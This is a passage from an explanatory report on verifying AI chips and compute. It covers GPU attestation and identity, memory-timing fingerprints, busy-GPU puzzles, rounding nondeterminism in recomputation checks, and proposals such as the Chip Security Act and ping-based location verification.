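A unique number helps an owner recognise a GPU, but it also lets others track it. According to NVIDIA's privacy notice for its remote service, the company collects IP addresses and the certificates that uniquely identify each GPU, partly for security and troubleshooting, and deletes them when it no longer needs them. NVIDIA can therefore link a particular chip to a network address each time a customer uses the service.

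AMD lets cloud companies hide which processor a customer's virtual machine runs on. Normally, a report from one of AMD's server processors includes a chip number and is signed with a key unique to that chip. A cloud company can instead obtain a signing key from AMD and load it onto many of its servers. It can also have the chip number replaced with zeros. The customer can still verify that the virtual machine runs on a genuine AMD processor.

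That is enough for a customer who mainly wants to keep data private, but it makes counting processors impossible. If a verifier receives *n* valid reports with the same shared key and no chip numbers, they could come from any number of processors between 1 and *n*. A shared key can therefore make many processors look like one, which is the reverse of the Alder Lake error. A registry of AI chips would have to require unique identities or accept another way of counting.

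### Which programs ran, and for how long

Like other measurements, NVIDIA's do not show which programs customers ran or for how long. A GPU that spent a month training a model could return the same measurements as one that had been idle, if nobody changed its firmware or settings.

In *WarpGuard*, Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) tried to attest the execution itself. They wrote that existing GPU attestation was limited to checks when a program is loaded. Their system records the path a job takes through its instructions on both the CPU and the GPU, and a verifier compares this with the paths the program allows.

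Before the job runs, WarpGuard maps the permitted paths. For each place in the CPU program that starts a GPU program, or kernel, it also lists the hashes of the kernels that may start there and the number of threads each may use. During the job, WarpGuard intercepts every launch and records the kernel's hash, its thread settings and the place that started it. The verifier needs all of this because a genuine kernel can still be the wrong one. In the paper's example, a robot's computer should run a model that detects obstacles but instead runs a legitimate model that does not suit the task.

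Recording every thread separately would produce too much data. NVIDIA's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, and the threads in a warp usually execute the same instruction together. WarpGuard therefore makes one 16-byte record per warp at each step. For a kernel with 32,000 threads and ten steps, that is

1,000 warps × 10 steps × 16 bytes = 160,000 bytes

compared with 5.12 million bytes for individual threads. The saving is smaller if threads in the same warp take different paths.

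Each record includes the number of the multiprocessor that ran the warp, which can change from one run to the next. WarpGuard's verifier groups the records by that number and checks each group against the permitted paths. If it instead compared a hash of the complete records with one from an earlier run, an untampered job could fail because the GPU had placed its work differently. That would repeat the likely mistake in the games' licence checks. The paper does not make this comparison, which is inferred from the record format.

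The prototype detected the GPU attacks that Lindenmeier and colleagues tested, with what they call moderate slowdowns. They built it on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, whose CPU and GPU share 8 gigabytes of memory. The prototype works entirely in software, and its design assumes that nobody has tampered with the operating system or the GPU driver. In a data centre, the company under inspection would usually control both, so an outside verifier could not rely on the records without further protection. The GPU also stores its records in its own memory and sends them in batches, so the guarantee is probabilistic rather than cryptographic, as Lindenmeier and colleagues acknowledge.

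Even in a trustworthy version, the records would not show which data a model was trained on, because two training runs can use the same kernels on different data and both stay within the permitted paths. The launch records include a counter but no clock, so a verifier could see how many times a kernel started and with how many threads, but would need other evidence to work out how long the GPU was busy.

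## 2024 to 2026: recognising hardware by how it behaves

Signed attestation works only on chips whose manufacturer has built in a key, and many rented GPUs have no key that a customer can use. Researchers have looked for other evidence that a customer or inspector can measure, such as how long a chip takes to read its memory or how it rounds a sum. A provider cannot alter these measurements by editing a model name. But they depend on the chip's software and on what else the chip is doing, so one chip may behave differently from day to day.

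### A map of memory delays

Alpay and Alpay designed their test for someone who rents a GPU, can run only ordinary programs on it, and doubts the provider's description. The provider might have supplied a cheaper model, moved the job to another card or given the wrong location for the server.

A GPU's multiprocessors sit at different places on the die, and an on-chip network connects them to the memory. A read therefore takes slightly longer from some multiprocessors than from others. The test program makes one multiprocessor at a time read from a chosen region of memory, in a chain where each read must finish before the next can start, and counts the clock cycles. It bypasses the multiprocessor's private cache, which would hide the differences. The result is a table of delays:

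L(s, r) = cycles that multiprocessor *s* needs to read memory region *r*

The games on Alder Lake probably failed because a value in the fingerprint depended on the core that read it. Here, that dependence makes the fingerprint useful. The program visits every multiprocessor, so the scheduler cannot change the result by moving work around. The method still uses one self-report, because the program labels each row with the number that the multiprocessor reports for itself.

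The program condenses the readings into a summary and produces a certificate containing hashes of the summary, the program and its settings. A verifier can check the certificate without a GPU and use the hashes to detect later changes to the summary. By inference, the hashes cannot show whether a GPU produced the timings, because the software that records them runs on the provider's machine. Alpay and Alpay limit the method to cooperative hosts and consider vendor attestation stronger where it exists.

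To test whether the map stays the same, they kept an RTX 5090, a consumer card, fully busy for six hours and measured it about once a minute. All 170 multiprocessors appeared in each of the 358 snapshots. A multiprocessor's delay typically varied by 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average. Every later map had a correlation of at least 0.9997 with the first, where 1 is a perfect match. A second card's results were similarly steady with 60, 80 and 90 gibibytes of its memory in use.

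This is good evidence that heavy work does not disturb the map within one session. A registry would also need the map to survive restarts, driver updates and years of use, but Alpay and Alpay report no tests of this.

### What the 100% result compares

The second card was an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation model of the same generation. To see whether the maps could distinguish the two dies, Alpay and Alpay adjusted each multiprocessor's readings to have the same average and spread, which left only the pattern. For each multiprocessor, they then found the most similar pattern among all the others and assigned the multiprocessor to the card that pattern came from. The two cards have 170 and 188 multiprocessors, and all 358 assignments were correct.

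The paper describes this as separating distinct Blackwell dies with 100% accuracy. But the cards are different products, and a customer could tell them apart by counting their multiprocessors. Their second-level caches also differ, at 96 and 128 mebibytes. The classifier could not use the multiprocessor count directly, but it could use any pattern shared by all cards of one product. Because the experiment used only one card of each product, it cannot show whether the classifier detected a difference between products or between individual chips.

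In a data centre full of RTX 5090s, the main concern is one 5090 being swapped for another. Testing whether the maps can detect this swap would require measuring several cards of the same model, each in several sessions. To detect it, the maps would have to differ more between cards than between sessions on one card.

Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that their comparison does not settle this. They cite two earlier papers on GPU side channels, from 2018 and 2023, as evidence that chips of the same model can be told apart. Neither of those papers tested this map, so its error rate for two chips of the same model is unknown.

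### Recognising the architecture and the location

A second version of the program tries to recognise the type of GPU. It reads 64 places spread across nearly the whole memory and bypasses the shared cache as well. An algorithm then looks for two groups of multiprocessors with contrasting delays.

| GPU | Multiprocessors | Groups found | Correlation between the groups' delays | Extra delay across the divide |
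|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | No real division | 0.00 | None |
| H200 | 132 | 66 and 66 | −0.95 | 31 cycles |
| B200 | 148 | 74 and 74 | −0.76 | 30 cycles |

On the B200, a multiprocessor took 278 cycles to read memory belonging to its own die and 308 cycles to read memory belonging to the other. The difference is 15.5 billionths of a second, about 340 times the typical variation on the RTX 5090. The B200 appears to software as one GPU, so this test reveals the two dies that the device list doesn't show.

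The H200 also divides into two equal halves, with almost the same delay between them, but Alpay and Alpay attribute this to its partitioned cache. An inspector who assumed that every such division marked a boundary between dies would mistake the H200 for a two-die package. The test can recognise a known architecture by its pattern, but only after someone has established what each pattern means.

Legitimate settings could also cause false alarms. A program on a MIG slice can use only that slice's multiprocessors, so its map would lack the rows for the rest of the GPU. Alpay and Alpay treat missing multiprocessors as a sign of a failed measurement. A verifier that requires the full map might therefore reject a genuine GPU that an administrator had split. This is an inference, since they did not test a divided GPU.

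For location, the certificate includes the time that messages take to travel between the server and computers at known places. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, *c*, so a round trip of time *t* limits the distance to

r = ½ × t × ⅔c

For a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, *r* is about 79 kilometres. Each measurement gives a circle on the map, and the server must be somewhere inside all the circles.

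How well this works depends on how close the nearest landmark is. For a server that was supposed to be in Sofia, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, which excluded New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik. For the B200, Alpay and Alpay used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement probes, and got 169 responses. They discarded one because its time was physically impossible for the probe's registered position. The other 168 placed the server within 44 kilometres of the claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest probe gave the 79-kilometre circle, so the 44-kilometre figure depends on combining the readings. They used the same network to place the V100 within 270 kilometres of its declared site.

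A fast reply shows that a server is near a landmark, but a slow one shows little because congestion or the host itself can add delay. The messages also time the server's network connection, not the GPU. Alpay and Alpay argue that the memory map ties the reply to a particular die, but a full map of the B200 takes about 2.5 seconds to measure, far too long for a reply timed in milliseconds. The connection between the location and the GPU therefore depends on the two results being in one certificate, and it is weaker than a reader might assume from the figures for each result.

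### Puzzles that show how busy a GPU is

A verifier may also want to know whether a GPU is in use. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) studied whether someone could infer this without trusting the GPU or the server. The verifier sends a puzzle and times the answer. If other work is competing for the same part of the GPU, the answer takes longer.

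| Measurement | What the GPU has to do | What a slow answer suggests | GPU tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash search | Try inputs until a hash falls below a target | Other work is using the cores or memory | T4 |
| Repeated squaring | Square a large number many times, each step needing the last result | Other work is using the general-purpose cores | T4 |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns | Other work is using the tensor cores, which do most AI arithmetic | H100 |
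| Memory residency | Hash randomly chosen parts of a 60-gigabyte dataset stored on the GPU | Something has pushed the dataset out of the GPU's memory | H100 |

The time a hash search takes depends on luck. If the GPU tries *R* inputs a second and each succeeds with probability *p*, a solution takes 1/(Rp) seconds on average. Halving the GPU's available speed doubles that average, but the time for a single solution varies widely. The average time over *n* solutions has a relative spread of 1/√n, which is 22% for the 20 solutions that Monfared and colleagues suggest as a minimum. A small competing job could go unnoticed within that spread. The time for repeated squaring is much more predictable because the number of steps is fixed.

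In the T4 tests, a small language model that used 2 gigabytes of memory slowed the hash search moderately, and one that used 9 gigabytes slowed it more. On the H100, larger models also delayed the matrix puzzles more.

The memory test gave the clearest separation. A response took over 350 milliseconds longer when the dataset was in the server's main memory instead of the GPU's own. Smaller models could run alongside the dataset, but a model with 72 billion parameters did not fit, so part of the dataset moved out of the GPU's memory and the response slowed visibly. The verifier sends these challenges at random moments up to two minutes apart, so they barely affect power use or the speed of other work. But the dataset occupies 60 gigabytes of memory that the owner cannot otherwise use, while the other three measurements take up computing time continuously.

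These results show that something is competing for the GPU, but they do not identify the program or the data. The background jobs in the tests were language models running inference, so the results do not show how training would look. Monfared and colleagues set no formal thresholds and do not report rates of false alarms or missed use.

Any threshold would have to be specific to the GPU model, because a slower GPU takes longer even when it is idle. If a registry mistakenly listed a card as a faster model, the card would look busy when idle. The same could happen if the verifier expected a whole GPU but the puzzle ran on a MIG slice. Both cases are inferences, but they show that a timing check still needs a correct hardware identity.

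The verifier must also check the answers. For the matrix puzzle, it can avoid repeating the whole multiplication. If the GPU returns *C* as the product of *A* and *B*, the verifier picks a random list of zeros and ones, *x*, and checks whether

A(Bx) = Cx

A wrong *C* passes one such check at most half the time, and passes all five at most one time in 32. At this matrix size, five checks need about 2,200 times fewer multiplications than the original problem. However, Monfared and colleagues warn that rounding in ordinary GPU arithmetic can make the two sides differ slightly even when the GPU has done everything correctly. A verifier would have to accept any difference below some limit or use exact whole-number arithmetic.

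### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

The same problem affects any check by recomputation, in which a verifier repeats part of a job and compares the results. To check a training run, the verifier needs the original starting point, the data and their order. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two honest runs from different random starts end with different models, so there is no single correct result to compare against. Even with the same starting point, data and order, different hardware can produce different numbers.

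A sum from Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, shows why. FP16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, has so few digits that near 65,504 it can store only every thirty-second whole number. In that format:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

In the second line, the sum in brackets should be −65,503, but the nearest number the format can store is −65,504, so the 1 disappears. Both lines follow the rules of the arithmetic and differ only in which addition comes first.

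A large matrix multiplication contains billions of additions, which GPUs divide among many circuits. Badash and colleagues worked out the order of the additions by feeding chosen numbers to tensor cores. On Ampere, the generation of the A100, a tensor core adds the first eight products to the running total and then the next eight. On Hopper, it adds all sixteen at once and keeps one more bit of precision.

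The paper illustrates the consequences by multiplying two short lists of numbers whose exact product is 0.002. An A100, from the Ampere generation, returned 0.0020, and an L40S, from the Lovelace generation, returned 0. The paper reports elsewhere that Lovelace adds in the same structure as Ampere, so the difference may have come from a different software routine and not the circuits.

Mathematical libraries contain many routines for the same multiplication and select the one predicted to be fastest on the hardware. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven multiplications with identical inputs on an A100, an L40S and an H100. With NVIDIA's standard library, the A100 and L40S gave different results on all seven, the H100 and L40S on five, and the A100 and H100 on four. Where two GPUs gave different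 results, 88 to 99% of the individual numbers differed, though by less than five parts in a million of the output's scale.

A language model can magnify such a rounding difference. It chooses each token (a word or part of one) by comparing scores, and if two scores are nearly equal, the difference can change which is higher. The model then generates every later token from a different text.

Results can differ even on a single GPU. In *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, Chen (2026) used one RTX 4090 and changed only the routine that performed the model's 8-bit multiplications. The two routines gave identical results in just 8 of the model's 196 layers.

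Other causes can look like hardware differences. One of the models that Cooper and colleagues tested inserts the current date into its instructions. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different answers on different GPUs only because the date had changed. They kept the date constant in their reported experiments. An auditor who replays last month's work on a different GPU could easily blame the hardware for differences caused by the date.

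### Making the results match exactly

One solution is to make every GPU follow the same steps. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) tried this by rounding intermediate results to fewer digits. This usually removes small differences, but two nearly equal values can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded certain values, and the auditor copies those decisions. This method gave identical results on three types of NVIDIA GPU, but it requires storing the records.

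Cooper and colleagues instead wrote multiplication routines whose order of addition depends only on the size of the matrices. They also avoided the tensor cores, whose internal arithmetic NVIDIA does not document. All seven multiplications then matched bit for bit on the three GPUs. The routines cover the layers that do most of a language model's arithmetic, but some operations, such as attention, still run on the original software.

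Chen made the two 8-bit routines agree by changing the scales, the factors that convert whole numbers back to ordinary ones, to powers of two. Multiplying by a power of two normally changes only a number's exponent and loses no digits, so the order of operations no longer matters. All 196 layers then matched. In three model sizes, a standard measure of prediction error changed by between −0.28% and +0.48%.

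These methods require the provider to change how it runs its models. Badash and colleagues leave the provider's GPU unchanged and simulate its tensor cores on an ordinary processor. Their simulators matched the real hardware in all 100,000 random multiplications they tried, across three generations of NVIDIA GPU. They have not yet connected the simulators to a complete model, and the auditor must know which GPU did the original work.

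### Setting a tolerance

If results cannot match exactly, the verifier has to decide how much difference to accept. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a protected processor recalculates some of a GPU's training steps, and a rule that required identical numbers would have rejected every honest run. The simplest alternative accepts a result if

|provider's result − verifier's result| ≤ τ

where τ is the tolerance. A low τ causes false alarms, and a high one lets real changes through.

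*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of setting the allowed error for inference. The first calculates the largest rounding error that each operation could produce. An honest result cannot exceed this limit, so it causes no false alarms. The second measures the actual differences between GPUs. For language models and similar networks, the measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter. In tests, up to 2.4% of deliberate changes to one language model's results passed under the calculated limit. None passed under the measured limits, even when these were made three times looser. The measured limits also caused no false alarms.

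Measured limits are therefore better at catching changes, but only the calculated ones hold for a GPU that nobody has tested. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) extended the measured approach to training and to a wider range of hardware: nine NVIDIA GPU models and AMD's MI300X. Its verifier repeats a stretch of training and compares gradients, the numbers that determine how training adjusts the model. It sets limits at many points in the distribution of differences instead of using a single τ, so it catches a large change to a few numbers even when the average difference is small.

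| Work | What the verifier compares | Hardware | Honest results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Results of single operations during inference | Four NVIDIA GPU models | None in the tests |
| Su and colleagues | Gradients during training | Nine NVIDIA GPU models and one from AMD | At most 0.43% with the limits as measured; at most 1.1% with tripled limits reused in a new setting |
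| Karvonen and colleagues | Tokens chosen during inference | A100 and H200 | Set in advance at 1% |

The 1.1% in the table came from limits that Su and colleagues measured on one dataset and reused on another. When they reused limits between three types of GPU, they saw no false rejections. So in these tests, changing the dataset caused more false rejections than changing the type of GPU. They caution that a substantial change to the hardware or software could still make the limits invalid.

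Small error rates also add up. In one setting that Su and colleagues recommend, the verifier checks 25 stretches of a training run, and a provider that fails any of them loses its payment and part of a deposit. If each honest stretch fails with probability *f*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)²⁵

At 1.1%, this is 24%, and at 0.055%, the average rate when they reused limits in new settings, it is 1.4%. A government that applied such a check to thousands of training runs would need a second stage to examine the failures before accusing anyone.

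The third row of the table comes from *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which checks a language model's choice of tokens. A model normally picks tokens partly at random, but if the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, over 98% of their choices match. Where they differ, the verifier measures how much higher its own token scored than the provider's, and it averages this difference over many tokens. After about 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect a provider that had compressed a model's weights to 4 bits.

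The method was less sensitive when the hardware differed. For one model, Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest results from A100s and H200s, which widened the range of normal scores. Large changes still stood out, but a small change to the randomness of the model's choices became hard to detect. That change was easy to detect when the provider and verifier used the same type of GPU and the same software.

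Karvonen and colleagues also had to decide which honest results to include. A different software package running the same model produced differences about as large as those from a known shortcut, which is to store some intermediate values at lower precision. They left that package out of the main pool. Including it would have made the shortcut look normal, but excluding it means that a provider who used the package in good faith would be flagged. The right choice depends on what the customer agreed to accept, which measurement can't determine.

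Longer recalculations need wider tolerances, since small differences accumulate. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found larger errors when the verifier repeated longer stretches of work. For inference in bfloat16, another common 16-bit format, the errors were too large for a meaningful guarantee. Su and colleagues showed that wider tolerances can let deliberate changes pass, using an older method that compares whole models by a single distance. The method rejected all of their changes when it checked one language model after every training step, but accepted all of them when checks were 2,000 steps apart. Their own limits rejected the changes in both cases.

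Some errors are too small for any workable tolerance to catch. Chen put five kinds of rounding fault into a model's arithmetic and set the tolerance τ to one step between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers, the smallest value that lets honest results differ at all. The checks missed four of the five faults every time, because those faults also changed a result by at most one step. A lower τ would have rejected honest results along with the faulty ones.

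Small accepted differences matter more in training, where each step builds on the last. If each of 1,000 steps were off by 0.9τ in the same direction, all would pass, but together they could move the model by 900τ. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* addresses this with a running budget. The verifier checks steps at random and subtracts every difference it finds, even those below the tolerance, from the budget.

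### Rounding as a fingerprint

The differences that hinder recomputation can also help identify hardware. Monfared and colleagues propose running a fixed set of calculations, collecting the small errors in the results and hashing them. They rely on earlier research that found these errors are stable on GPUs of the same model and differ between models. A verifier could use the hash to detect that a job had run on the wrong type of GPU, but not to recognise an individual chip.

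A hash of rounding errors can change even when the hardware does not, as can the hardware fingerprints in game licences. Chen's two routines would probably have given one RTX 4090 two different fingerprints. Cooper and colleagues used software to search for the fastest routine for each of nine multiplications. When they repeated the search on the same GPU, the software chose a different routine for one of them. An update or a new search could therefore make an unchanged card look like another model. This would repeat the Alder Lake error, but with arithmetic results instead of CPUID as the identifier. No one has reported such a case, and a verifier could reduce the risk by specifying the exact routine.

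A fingerprint can also mistake two GPU models for one. The A100 and H100 gave identical results in three of the seven multiplications that Cooper and colleagues ran with the standard library, so a fingerprint based on those three could not have told them apart. The team's own routines give identical results on all three GPUs, so the results of layers that use them would not reveal which GPU was used.

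An auditor using the simulators from Badash and colleagues has to choose the one that matches the provider's GPU. If the provider's records listed an H100 as an A100, the auditor would simulate the wrong order of addition, and an honest result could fail. The auditor could then try the simulators for other generations, and a match with the one for Hopper, the H100's generation, would support the provider's calculation and expose the mistake in the records. This use of the simulators is an inference, and it might not distinguish an A100 from an L40S, because their tensor cores appear to add in the same way.

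## Proposals to verify AI compute, to December 2026, and what a wrong identity would do to them

An auditor who finds one H100 listed as an A100 can correct the record by hand, but the schemes that researchers and lawmakers have proposed since 2023 would depend on records of hundreds of thousands of accelerators, held by many companies in many countries. Some would check where a chip is, and others would check how much computation it has done or what it ran. The harm from a wrong identity depends on which of these an official is checking.

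### Early research, 2023 and 2024

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described how governments could check rules on large training runs. Accelerators would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory, and companies would keep enough training records to explain the snapshots. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could quietly collect a large number of untracked chips. This monitoring amounts to a chip registry, which needs a separate identity for every chip.

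Other researchers asked only where the chips were, because the United States had restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China since 2022. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed locating a chip by timing its replies to servers at known places. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* says this is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and precise enough to help enforce export controls. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that GPS signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre. In December 2024, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* argued that controls on AI chips were hard to target well, partly because exporters and officials lacked reliable information.

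Sales records could not show where the chips were. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) reports that in its 2025 financial year, NVIDIA booked $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue, to customers billed in Singapore, but less than 2% of its revenue came from products shipped there. A registry built from invoices would have put many of those chips in the wrong country, even without any smuggling.

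### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of representatives, including Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster, introduced a matching bill in the House. The act would require exporters of advanced AI chips to be able to verify where the chips are. The first version gave exporters 180 days to comply, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

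That August, Huizenga drafted a version, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), as an amendment to a larger bill. It extended the deadline to a year. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department promptly if they had credible information that a product was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with. The department could also keep a record of every covered product, with its location and current user.

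The draft lists several acceptable ways to verify location and allows others that the department approves. Each needs a different kind of identity, but the draft does not specify which, so the second column is an inference.

| Way to verify location | What the checker has to identify |
|---|---|
| Regular on-site audits or inventories | Each physical part, for instance by its serial number |
| Certification by a US-headquartered company that it can account for all its products | How many products there are, and which of them the law covers |
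| Timed replies to a trusted server | Each chip, by a key that signs its reply |

The draft leaves unclear what counts as one product. Its definition covers both the controlled chips and the computers that contain them, so a server with eight GPUs could be one entry in the record or eight. A bracketed drafting note reads, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act 42 to 0. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), calls for reliable verification of whether a product has been illegally diverted to "destinations of concern". This is easier than finding a chip's exact location, because a move between two permitted countries would not matter. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that companies could comply with a single method and that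 inspections need only be periodic. Surprise visits would provide much better evidence, because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare.

Lawmakers moved in July to add the Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the plan. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval the sponsors needed.

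The defence bill's text came out on 8 December and contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). These are almost certainly the Act's provisions, though negotiators may have changed the details since the committee vote. The House could vote within days, but the Act was not yet law on 8 December.

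### Whether the tracking is feasible

The chip industry opposed the Act early. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, and other trade groups asked the House committee to reconsider requirements they called "burdensome" and to begin with a technical feasibility review. In March 2026, the association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

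Foster gave a different account in November, telling MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately agreed during technical discussions that the company could do what the Act required. He remembered their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they had never put it in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

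Both sides have an interest in the answer. Foster co-sponsored the bill and was recalling an unrecorded conversation, while the association represents companies that would bear the costs. The technical evidence mostly supports Foster on NVIDIA's recent GPUs. Researchers had demonstrated the timing method on H100s by 2025, using ordinary rented cloud servers as the landmarks, and IAPS researchers estimated that the necessary firmware update might cost less than a million dollars.

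But a demonstration on one model doesn't show that a worldwide system would work for every controlled chip, and some of those chips lack the hardware for signed attestation. NVIDIA's engineers could therefore be right about their own products even if a mandate for the whole industry proved hard to meet. The association can fairly call a system of that size "untested", but not the method.

Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that NVIDIA had deployed its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect and prevent smuggling (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Customers choose whether to install it, so a smuggler presumably wouldn't. It could help an honest company show where its chips are, and might free officials to look harder at everyone else.

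Supporters and opponents also disagree about what the Act would allow. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The passage it quotes is weaker than a ban. It states only that nothing in the Act may be construed as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip, which should reassure buyers that the Act itself would not force a kill switch on them.

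### CSET's assessment of location checks

In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published a study comparing physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. The researchers judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies, which CSET calls ping-based location verification, met all four criteria, as Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, explained to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*.

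The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions about costs and smuggling. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This is strong evidence that the ranking does not depend on any single assumption in the model, but weaker evidence about real smugglers, because nobody knows how many there are or how they would react.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends using pings to find suspicious cases and inspections to investigate them. Companies would at first choose their own method, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could later make one compulsory. A single organisation would keep track of where every chip is supposed to be, even if the chip changed hands several times. A certified third party would run the servers.

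Hardware identity matters most in this central record. A ping can establish only that the holder of a certain key replied from within some distance of a server. The record has to link that key to a particular chip and its buyer, for instance a B200 that a company in Malaysia bought in March. If that entry is wrong, an accurate ping will produce a false alarm or let a diverted chip pass.

CSET estimates that the network would need between 39 and 500 servers, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026). IAPS had earlier estimated that each server would cost about $25,000 a year. At that price, the network would cost between about $1 million and $12.5 million a year, excluding staff, inspections and changes to the chips. CSET calls the total cost feasible but "non-trivial".

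A chip could sign its reply using ordinary software, firmware or new hardware. Software is the cheapest and least secure. New hardware would be the most secure but would not help with chips already in use. CSET prefers firmware, which a company can update on existing chips. Signing time matters in all three designs, because every extra millisecond adds about 100 kilometres to the calculated distance. A verifier could subtract the usual signing time for that chip model, but if the record named the wrong model, the verifier would subtract the wrong amount and misjudge the distance. This risk is an inference from the method, and no one has reported such a case.

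Pings have limits even when all the identities are right. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that they provide little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A chip can also remain at its registered address while someone in another country uses it over the internet. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld, says the defence bill separately requires the Commerce Department to license such remote access.

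R Street objects that the system would create new targets for hackers, both in the chips and in the network of servers. It is right about the servers, which would be new and connected to every tracked chip. Its warning about the chips is less certain. GPUs with attestation already send signed reports through the host server's software, so a location check might not require giving the chip's security processor its own network connection. CSET concludes that location checks would generate useful leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention.

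### Measuring what the chips do

A chip's location does not indicate how much computation it has done. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The US also had a reporting rule based on training compute until January 2025, when it revoked the rule. Ansari reviewed these rules and found that regulators relied on companies' self-reported figures, and that no regulator had an independent technical way to verify those figures.

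Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy covers 20 hardware-level mechanisms for monitoring compute, verifying claims about it or enforcing limits on it, and rates each on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud billing records are already deployable, although they cover only one provider at a time and miss companies that own their machines. Power meters can reveal a large group of busy chips, but cannot on their own distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

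Programs that classify jobs by their use of power, memory and network connections have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Researchers assumed a cooperative cloud company in those tests and have not systematically tried the programs on disguised jobs.

A meter on the chip would give more direct evidence, but Ansari rates it as still needing research and development. One proposal would scatter small security circuits across the chip, each with an allowance that decreases as the chip computes. With 10,000 circuits of up to 40,000 transistors each, the total is

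10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Another design puts a "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure, where it would monitor every instruction and prevent the same operations from being counted twice. A cheaper route is to reuse the performance counters that GPUs already have. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a dishonest owner, because engineers designed the counters for debugging.

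Ansari uses an estimate from earlier research and expects on-chip mechanisms to take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in all. The mechanisms a treaty would need most are therefore the least ready. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, is more optimistic about some kinds of agreement but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons.

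### False alarms, miscounts and false acceptance

The Alder Lake failures were false alarms. The licence checks refused legitimate hardware, and that refusal was the only documented harm in the games. A compute-verification scheme could also miscount, recording more or fewer accelerators than exist, or falsely accept hardware that it should reject.

No public record describes inconsistent self-reports causing any of these errors in an accelerator-verification scheme. The cases below are inferences from how the proposals and the hardware work.

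In **location checks**, a wrong identity would most likely cause a false alarm. The ROCm 7.0 software update gave the partitions of each AMD accelerator package new UUIDs. If the central record identified accelerators by UUID, a similar update could make the registered identifiers disappear and unfamiliar ones appear at the same address. An official might conclude that the owner had moved the registered chips abroad and installed others.

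Signed keys prevent this error if the record uses the device identity key, which survives updates. Replacing a faulty GPU can still cause a false alarm, because the new chip has a different key, so the record has to include the repair. Network delay can also cause false alarms. In *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a user in British Columbia timed replies from nearby data centres of two cloud companies. The delays from one company were so much longer that the calculated distance reached across the Pacific.

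How often delay causes false alarms depends on the rule. If a chip must prove that it is inside a permitted region, a slow connection will make chips that are really there fail. If officials investigate only chips whose quick replies place them near a server in a forbidden region, a slow connection will cause no false alarms, but some diverted chips will go unnoticed.

For **training-compute totals**, the main danger is a miscount. An auditor without an on-chip meter might estimate the total as

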